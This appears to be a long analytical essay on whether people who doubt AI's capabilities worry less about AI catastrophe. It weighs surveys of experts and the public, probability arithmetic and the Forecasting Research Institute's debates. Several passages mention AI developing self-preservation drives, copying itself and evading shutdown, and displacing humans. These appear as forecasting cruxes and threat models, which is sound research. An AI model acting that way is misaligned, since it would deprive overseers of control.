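Someone who accepts that powerful AI means doom, and is sure that doom will not happen, must doubt that anyone will build powerful AI. With r at 100%, the formula gives powerful AI a probability of zero. This reasoning is valid and need not involve wishful thinking. But it requires a very high conditional risk, such as the one Aaron Scher's warning about superintelligence implies. Most people think the risk is much lower, so their confidence that humanity will survive gives them almost no reason to doubt AI's future abilities.

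Someone can accept Scher's claim without doubting the technology. Governments may ban powerful AI before anyone builds it, and a person who trusts them to do so can reject doom and still believe that engineers could build superintelligence within a decade.

The reverse inference also depends on why she rules out catastrophe. She may have a good reason, such as a well-supported view of how governments respond to danger. But if she rules it out because she cannot bear to think about it, her new P(A) is no guide to what engineers will achieve, even though the arithmetic is correct.

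In practice, few people have a fixed figure for the conditional risk. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Of 200 possible futures, 100 have powerful AI, and the conditional risk is 10% in half of those and 90% in the other half. Ruling out catastrophe removes 5 futures from the low-risk half and 45 from the high-risk half, leaving 45 and 5. P(A) falls from 50% to 33%, but among the remaining futures with powerful AI, the chance that the risk was high falls from 50% to 10%. Her confidence that there will be no catastrophe should therefore mainly make her think that powerful AI would be less dangerous than she feared, and only partly make her doubt that it will arrive.

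### Coherent people can produce almost any correlation

Doubt about AI's capabilities can correlate with less worry about catastrophe even among people whose beliefs are coherent, meaning that the probabilities they assign follow the rules of probability. So if capability skeptics turn out to worry less, that alone doesn't show that some of them adjust one belief to suit the other.

Suppose the people in one group agree that the risk would be 10% if powerful AI arrived, but disagree about whether it will arrive. Their estimates of total risk will differ only because their forecasts of capability do. In another group, everyone is sure that powerful AI is coming, but they disagree about how dangerous it will be. Some will be much more worried than others, and forecasts of capability will explain none of the difference.

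Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, and a short calculation shows where. Assume again that there is no risk without powerful AI, so that total risk is P(A) times the conditional risk. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log P(C) = log P(A) + log P(C|A)

Let a be the spread (the standard deviation) of log P(A) across the group, and b the spread of the logarithm of the conditional risk. If the two vary independently, the correlation between log P(A) and log P(C) is

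a ÷ √(a² + b²)

In base-10 logarithms, a spread of 0.5 means that people typically differ from the middle of the group by a factor of about three. Groups whose members make no mistakes can have very different correlations. If a and b are both 0.5, the correlation is 0.71, which most researchers would call strong. If people nearly agree about capability (a = 0.2, a factor of about 1.6) but typically differ by a factor of ten about its dangers (b = 1), the correlation is 0.20.

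Dropping the assumption of independence widens the range further. People who expect the most from AI may also tend to expect it to go well, as many enthusiasts do. If the logarithms of P(A) and the conditional risk have spreads of 0.2 and 1 and a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between capability and total risk becomes −0.33. Capability skeptics would then tend to be more worried, as Gary Marcus is about near-term harm, and their views could still be coherent.

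A correlation like those measured in surveys is therefore not evidence of bias until someone has compared it with the correlation that coherent people in the same group would produce. That comparison requires asking each person for the conditional risk as well as a forecast and a total risk. The formula is also only approximate for real answers, because probabilities cannot exceed 100% and some people see a risk even without powerful AI.

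### Where the inference fails

P(A) in the formula covers the years to 2100, so a forecast for the next decade can't replace it. A skeptic who gives powerful AI a 1% chance of arriving in each year from now on should put the chance that it arrives at just under 10% within ten years and about 52% by 2100. With a conditional risk of 10%, her estimate of the risk should be about 1% over the next decade and about 5% by the end of the century.

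Expecting very capable AI to arrive later can lower an estimate of risk substantially, as an example in Carlsmith's 2023 essay shows. He imagined an 80% chance that GPT-6, then years away, would be "scary smart", with a 50% chance of doom if it was and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The total chance of doom is then 40% plus 2%, or 42%. If the 80% is cut to 8%, the total falls only to about 13%, because the chance of doom without a scary smart GPT-6 rises from 2% to about 9%. Doom remains possible after a disappointing GPT-6 partly because other models will follow it.

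The inference also fails when someone treats a low probability as zero. The lowest estimate Carlsmith discusses came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Thorstad later called even that too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. Doubts about capability alone could hardly produce such a low number. If the risk given powerful AI is 10%, the chance of powerful AI would have to be 1 in 500,000. Someone who gives powerful AI a 10% chance would have to put the risk given powerful AI at 1 in 500,000, which requires an argument about safety rather than a prediction that capabilities will plateau.

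A skeptic who thinks she has proved that powerful AI is impossible should still allow for a mistake in the proof. If she is 95% sure of the proof, and would give powerful AI a 50% chance if it failed, then the probability of powerful AI is at least 2.5%. If the risk given powerful AI is 10%, the total risk is at least 0.25%. Whether this is worth acting on depends on what is at stake and how burdensome precautions would be, as Marcus recognized when he refused to risk humanity's survival on his own forecast.

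The remaining mistake is to drop the second half of the formula, the risk without powerful AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the risk differently, into existential outcomes that involve a specified AI catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. It points out that omitting the second part requires explicitly assuming that its probability is zero, and this holds for any such split.

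That assumption is hard to defend when AI can already help to design chemical weapons, and some of the danger grows with time even if the technology doesn't improve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, calls this "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given ability in use. At an illustrative hazard of 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is about 11%. The paper is about loss of control, which it assumes is less of a danger with weaker models. For today's systems, misuse is the more plausible source of a risk that accumulates in this way, and a forecast that AI will stall is no reason to lower an estimate of that risk.

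## Do people who expect less from AI also see less risk?

If people often dismiss AI risk because they doubt AI's capabilities, those who expect less from AI should worry less about it. Several surveys have asked about both, but only one researcher, using a small sample of experts, seems to have published how the answers are related. Polls of the public weakly suggest the opposite, that people who expect less from AI worry more.

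### Field's survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied (about 10%) rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

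The answers formed two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tended to think that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field based the clusters on the statements with the strongest correlations. These included neither of the two statements about how near or feasible AGI is, so the sharpest division in his sample was over whether people could control capable AI.

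Respondents were still divided on those two statements. For each of them, and for the statement that risks are overstated, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each of the three main groups.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
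| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

AI safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods and were the least likely to call the risks overstated. That fits the alleged pattern, but the group probably had only seven members, since each of its averages is a whole number of sevenths. By the same reasoning, there were probably 14 people from industry and 55 academics. The differences between these two groups are too small to mean much at these sizes.

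In an appendix, Field correlates agreement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" with the other answers, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Agreement correlated 0.33 with thinking the risks overstated, −0.31 with thinking that existing methods can produce AGI, and −0.24 with thinking that researchers should be concerned. So people who thought AGI too distant to worry about tended to see less risk, but only loosely. A correlation of 0.33 means one answer accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other, and with 111 respondents the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 0.5.

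Even this modest figure partly reflects the wording of the statement, which includes the inference from "far away" to "no need to worry". To agree with it, a person has to think both that AGI is far away and that it isn't worth worrying about. Stuart Russell, who in 2016 put superintelligence more than 25 years off and was worried anyway, would have had to disagree. So would someone who expects AGI next year and thinks it will be harmless. People who worry little also have a reason to agree with the statement whatever date they expect. A cleaner test would correlate a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a separate estimate of its risk, but Field asked for neither.

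Not all of his respondents who thought AGI was far off dismissed AI risk. While 42% said AGI was too far away to worry about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of misuse, or of dangers from AI well short of AGI.

In the written answers, some experts dismissed catastrophic risk because they doubted AI's capabilities, while others rejected that reasoning. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said that neural networks could never produce AGI but people could certainly put them in the wrong place, such as in direct control of a vehicle. A third thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. Field published a selection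 of these answers, so they don't show how common each view was.

Field also asked when respondents would like AGI to be built, from "never" to "as fast as possible". Their answers were closely related to their views on risk, but had a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Larger surveys have the data but not the comparison

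Researchers can also doubt today's methods without expecting a long wait for AGI. The technology news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Some of those who said a breakthrough was needed must therefore expect it soon or think it has already happened. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Given these percentages, at least 16 of the 103 researchers both thought a breakthrough was necessary and found such a risk plausible.

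AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the results of its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. This survey is the source of the 2047 median for machines that outperform humans at every task. AI Impacts also asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Three other versions of the question got similar answers, with medians of 5%, 5% and 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

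AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, 2,052 replied (10%), and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The median date for such machines had moved up to 2042, and the median risk had doubled to 10%. Both changes fit a link between expected capability and perceived risk. But the mean risk rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the median probably jumped because people tend to answer in round numbers. A change between two surveys also can't show whether the people who expected AI sooner feared it more.

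Neither survey seems to have a published figure for this. AI Impacts has compared other answers. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Anyone who can program a little could probably make the missing comparison for 2023, because AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for analyzing the data.

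A weak correlation in these data between the dates researchers expect human-level AI and their risk estimates would show little about whether people dismiss the near-term danger because they expect slow progress. Most versions of the extinction question set no deadline, so a researcher who expects human-level AI in 2090 instead of 2040 can coherently give the same chance that it will ever destroy humanity. AI Impacts added a version in 2023 that asks about the next 100 years, but both dates fall within that period too.

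The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, has also asked about both AI's capabilities and its risks. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In late spring the institute also asked for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. It doesn't seem to have published how the two forecasts correlate within any of the three groups. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's six questions had expected more from AI than he did and feared it less, so how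 soon a group expects AI to become capable is a poor guide to how much the group worries about it.

### A public that expects less and fears more

The panel's public members expected the slowest progress, but Americans in general still worry about AI. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News, 63% considered it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The two surveys questioned different people, and "somewhat likely" is not a probability, so these answers can't be compared exactly with the experts'.

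Most academic surveys of the public measure familiarity with AI, or trust in it, more directly than belief in its power. People who are more familiar with AI are often less concerned about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a survey of 1,330 US adults in May 2024, found that people's concern varied with their experience of chatbots, their trust in science, and whether they favored precaution or unrestricted innovation. It cites German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. But *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on ChatGPT in which people who knew more about the chatbot perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognize its benefits.

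Trust in AI partly reflects an opinion of what it can do, since few people trust a tool they think doesn't work. Using a nationally representative US survey from 2023, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that people with greater trust in AI were less inclined to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems. If people who call AI useless also tend to distrust it, many of them will want more restrictions on it, contrary to the accusation that doubters see no need for any. But people can also distrust AI because they think it is too powerful, and the finding doesn't separate them from those who think it is incompetent.

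General dislike of AI can produce this combination of low regard and high concern. Someone who dislikes AI may let that feeling guide their answers, and so rate its abilities low and its dangers high. This is an example of what psychologists call the affect heuristic, in which people judge things they dislike to be both less useful and more dangerous. Palm and colleagues point to earlier work in which "techno-skepticism" strongly predicted how far people supported uses of AI. The researchers measured it with statements that don't concern AI's abilities, such as that new technologies are more about making profits than improving people's lives.

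A person can also reason from low expectations of AI to greater concern about it, because for many people the main danger of AI is that it fails. Li and colleagues showed 960 US participants fictional cases of a chatbot going wrong, including one in which a cook asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but much less aware of problems in how companies build and release the systems. Li and colleagues also describe another study, in which people rated most chatbot risks as unlikely, except unhelpful answers and misinformation. Someone who worries about such failures becomes more concerned when she sees AI make mistakes.

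Dislike of AI could therefore hide the pattern that the accusers describe. Suppose that dislike correlates −0.5 with people's opinion of AI's abilities and 0.5 with their concern, and that nothing else connects opinion and concern. Those two would then correlate at −0.25 (−0.5 × 0.5), so people who think less of AI would tend to worry more. If some of these people also reason that weak AI can't be very dangerous, the correlation rises, perhaps to zero. A poll might then show no relation even though both the dislike and the reasoning were common. Polls that ask about jobs, privacy and misinformation also measure worries that don't require powerful AI, whereas the alleged inference applies mainly to catastrophes that do.

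### Direction, shared causes and who answers

Field's correlation of 0.33 could mean that respondents concluded from their forecasts that there was little to fear, or that people who feared little were readier to accept that AGI is far away. Even if the correlation were firmly established, it might be no larger than we would expect from people whose beliefs were merely consistent with each other.

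An experiment can separate cause from effect by changing one belief and seeing whether the other changes. Field tried something similar when he randomly assigned his respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. None of the texts was designed to change only the reader's forecast, as a test of the accusation would require.

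Unfamiliarity with the arguments may also lie behind both answers. Of Field's respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more able than their supervisors, 41% thought we can always just turn AI off, against 15% of those who knew it well. Field concludes that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is plausible, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and his experiment gives no sign that reading the arguments for a few minutes changes many people's minds.

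The Effective Altruism Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes a different shared cause. It claims that few people in machine learning are confident that AGI is far off or that it will go well, and that most have an unspoken sense that things turn out fine by default and nobody needs to change course without overwhelming evidence. A person with that outlook might agree both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that the risks are overstated, without inferring either from the other.

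The choice of respondents also affects the size of the correlation. Most of Field's safety researchers came from the AI safety fellowship during which he ran the survey. They were far from everyone else on both statements, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that differences among the three professional groups account for about a third of the 0.33 correlation. A sample drawn only from NeurIPS authors would probably have given a weaker one. Selection can have a much larger effect on the level of concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, ten times the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years of progress separated the surveys,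 but most people who attend such events already care about the question.

Even the AI Impacts surveys leave out people whose answers might change the results. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 invitations skipped the main conferences on AI ethics. AI ethics researchers often doubt the industry's claims but worry about harm that AI does now, so including more of them would probably weaken any link between expecting less from AI and worrying less about it. The AI Impacts researchers think their latest sample also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If the missing employees mostly expect fast progress and fear it, as Coxon and Hubinger do, including them would strengthen the link. Researchers' concerns also look different when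 they can describe them in their own words. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answer was generally not a threat to human existence.

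## When experts disagree about AI risk, is capability what divides them?

Correlations across a group can't show why two particular people disagree. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out by paying a small number of people with opposite views on AI risk to debate for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and the same team published a peer-reviewed article about it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

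### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's case fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The institute recruited two groups of 11. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who, in an earlier tournament, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The institute chose them for their low estimates of risk, not for their views on AI's abilities. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

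In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100, after which the world's annual output stays below $1 trillion, or its population below 1 million, for at least a million years. That is much narrower than Carlsmith's definition and would exclude, for example, a world in which AI permanently ruled over a billion people.

The skeptics read the main arguments for concern in advance, and members of the two groups debated in about 35 moderated video calls and on a private forum. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the way governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4.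 Final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so the two ranges did not overlap.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. When the institute asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched the arguments that side gave itself. Stubbornness isn't unique to debates about AI, either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

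### Dividing the risk by the chance of powerful AI

The participants also estimated the probability that nobody would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outdoes human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median answer was 12% among the concerned and 10% among the skeptics, so both groups strongly expected powerful AI, with the skeptics expecting it slightly more.

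If there is no risk without powerful AI, dividing each group's total risk by its probability of powerful AI gives its estimate of the risk given powerful AI. This is 20% ÷ 88%, or about 23%, for the concerned group and 0.12% ÷ 90%, or about 0.13%, for the skeptics, a difference of a factor of about 170. If the groups had swapped their forecasts of powerful AI and kept everything else the same, the concerned group's estimate of total risk would have risen from 20% to 20.5%, and the skeptics' would have fallen from 0.12% to 0.117%.

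These are medians, so dividing one by the other may give a number that no participant believed. But at least half of the skeptics who answered put the chance of powerful AI at 90% or more, so their conditional risk must be almost the same as their total risk. The skeptics also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% among the concerned. Subtracting these figures leaves the chance of powerful AI in wide use at about 70% for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned, which raises the skeptics' conditional risk only to about 0.17%.

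### A disagreement about 2450

An AI that outperforms people at most mental work may still be far from able to overpower them. The institute also asked participants when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI "has displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and has at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "Never".

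Skeptics' doubts about capability therefore concern a later stage of AI development. They told the institute that even after AI had mastered 95% of mental tasks, a "long tail" of important ones would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and thought that an AI would need both to gain control of resources. Some expected AI to run short of useful training data. One skeptic, given the alias James, said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the next few centuries instead of this century.

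The later date probably accounts for part of the gap, and doubts about AI's goals and humanity's fragility account for the rest. As a rough calculation, if the yearly chance of displacement were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% in 2450, the chance by 2100 would be about 12%, roughly a seventh of the concerned group's 88% for powerful AI. A skeptic who also thought such an AI as dangerous as the concerned group thinks powerful AI is (23%) would then put the total risk at 2.7%, still more than 20 times the skeptics' actual median of 0.12%. To reach that median by doubting capability alone, she would have to put the chance of displacement by 2100 at about 0.5%. That would be coherent if she expected almost nothing before 2100 and a great deal afterwards.

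The 405-year gap also reflects more than disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Someone who expects highly capable AI that stays under human control could also answer "2450". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked whether displacement would include people who defer to AI advisers that serve them well, or who gradually merge with AI. The institute says it still wants to explain the long interval between the skeptics' dates for powerful AI and for displacement.

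Of the questions about AI's economic effects, participants disagreed most on one about growth. The median concerned participant saw a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic saw a 2% chance. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. The 22 participants were also split on how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe, with ten thinking it would raise the risk, eight that it would lower it, and four that it would make no difference. Some reasoned that people must have learned to control AI for it to be that productive, while others thought such an AI would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

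### How the institute scored a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the matter in dispute. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All the questions are about events by 2030, except the one about growth. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the AI risk if it happened, and the researchers worked out the risk that these estimates implied if it didn't.

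The first score, the value of information, measures how far a person should expect the answer to move her. A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would also change her estimate a good deal. Write p for her present estimate of the risk, q for the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ for her estimates if it does and doesn't happen. Then

value of information = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

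where D(x, p) = x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)). D is zero when the estimate stays put and grows as it moves. The researchers chose a logarithmic score because many participants were revising very low estimates, and they thought that a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

In the institute's example, Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate of the risk to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, the question scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe would score 0.217, so the question scores about 2% as much. That made it one of the better questions for a concerned participant.

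The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people should expect their estimates to be once they know the answer to a question. The best convergent crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild". The institute illustrates it with the median pair, by this score, of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The skeptic, "Blake", put the AI risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant, "Yael", put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found those abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael's estimate would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance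 of the first outcome, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the question would remove 5.35% of their disagreement.

So the best crux was about a specific, threatening kind of capability. Other AI milestones were weaker cruxes, as the medians below show.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: AI risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: AI risk if yes / if no |
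|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities above | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI alone writes five review articles in good journals and five top-ten apps | 20% | 21% / 21% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reaches a set milestone in coding | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

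The skeptics expected slightly more from AI in mathematics and coding than the concerned group did, but success there would hardly have changed their estimates of the risk. The answers to the questions about articles and American growth would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group.

Some of these low scores have mundane explanations. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%, so no question can be expected to change her estimate much. The researchers also asked about one event at a time. If AI met every milestone on the list by 2030, the combined effect might be much larger than 5%, but nobody has estimated it.

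For each group, the most informative event that could happen by 2030 was a change of mind by people like themselves. If three of five named alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend) halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%. The median skeptic's estimate would not change. One skeptic explained that if these researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, he had no clear reason to change his mind when they changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they don't rule out simple deference.

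### Harm short of extinction

When asked for their best arguments, the skeptics gave six: that many things would have to go wrong in a short time; that killing everyone is hard; that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples; that there is no good evidence that AIs would want to harm people on a large scale; that people will probably solve the control problem; and that 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous. Only the last is mainly a doubt about capability, though how hard it is to kill everyone also depends on how capable the AI is.

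Several of these arguments apply to extinction much more than to other disasters, and the two groups' estimates are closer when harm is defined more broadly. The institute asked about a set of bad outcomes including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's ratings of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant saw a 35% chance that AI would cause one of these before 2100, and the median skeptic 7.6%. The skeptics gave higher estimates for the years after 2100, with medians of 12% for the next century and 20% for the eight centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned. Over the whole thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics.

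Nobody has a record of forecasting events centuries away, so I would not lean hard on the closeness of those last two figures.

The narrower gap before 2100 is more telling, because it shows that much of the skeptics' lack of worry is about human extinction. They were more worried than the concerned group about one outcome, putting the chance that human misuse of AI would cause the collapse in well-being by 2100 at 4%, against 2% among the concerned. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), also found concern about harms short of extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, and the median expert put it at 62%.

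Many of the 2023 skeptics also thought their own low estimates were alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. They don't fit the accusation that skeptics use doubt to dismiss the problem. But they had volunteered for a tournament about threats to humanity, which may have attracted few people who think AI is mostly hype.

### What happened to the forecasts

The institute ran the earlier tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments, but after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of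 existential risk*.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four of these were about AI milestones, and both groups had underestimated AI on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
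| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Across all 38 questions, domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Part of the reason may be that each field's experts expected more of their own technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Domain experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

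The tournament provides little evidence that forecasters who gave AI a 2% chance of an Olympiad gold medal are less reliable when they call extinction unlikely. If good short-run forecasters were also better at judging long-run danger, the more accurate participants should have leaned toward either high or low estimates of it. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and risk estimates, none of them statistically significant. This is a weak test, because the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and a forecaster can be good at one and poor at another. But the result gives neither side grounds to claim the better record.

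The 2023 project's figures also limit what the error can show. A skeptic who went from 90% to complete certainty that powerful AI will exist by 2100 would raise her estimate of the risk only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The surprise on the benchmarks bears more directly on the 2450 date and the assumption behind it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics started from the belief that the world usually changes slowly, which makes both rapid AI progress and sudden extinction look unlikely. If that belief was wrong about AI, there is some reason to trust it less about extinction. But it did rather well on the 38 questions as a whole, since individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

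A skeptic who underestimated AI's ability in mathematics has considerably less reason for a low estimate of the risk if that estimate rests on AI staying weak, but only slightly less if it rests on the difficulty of killing everyone.

### Arguments on a podcast

The 2023 participants were few and carefully chosen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied a larger and more public group, the guests of computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. The September 2026 version covers 493 episodes released from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's effects and broke the reasoning behind them into five kinds of premises: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

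The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. In each contradictory pair, they looked for the premises where the disagreement began. On average, 40% of these were claims about causes, 26% forecasts, 19% facts and 11% values. Forecasts made up only 11% of all premises in the arguments, so they were more than twice as common among the premises where disagreements began.

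Not all of those forecasts are about capability, and the disputes about capability may concern how fast it will grow more than its limits. The study compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether many good AIs could make one bad failure recoverable, and whether new defenses will meet new threats, as they usually have, when there may be no second chance.

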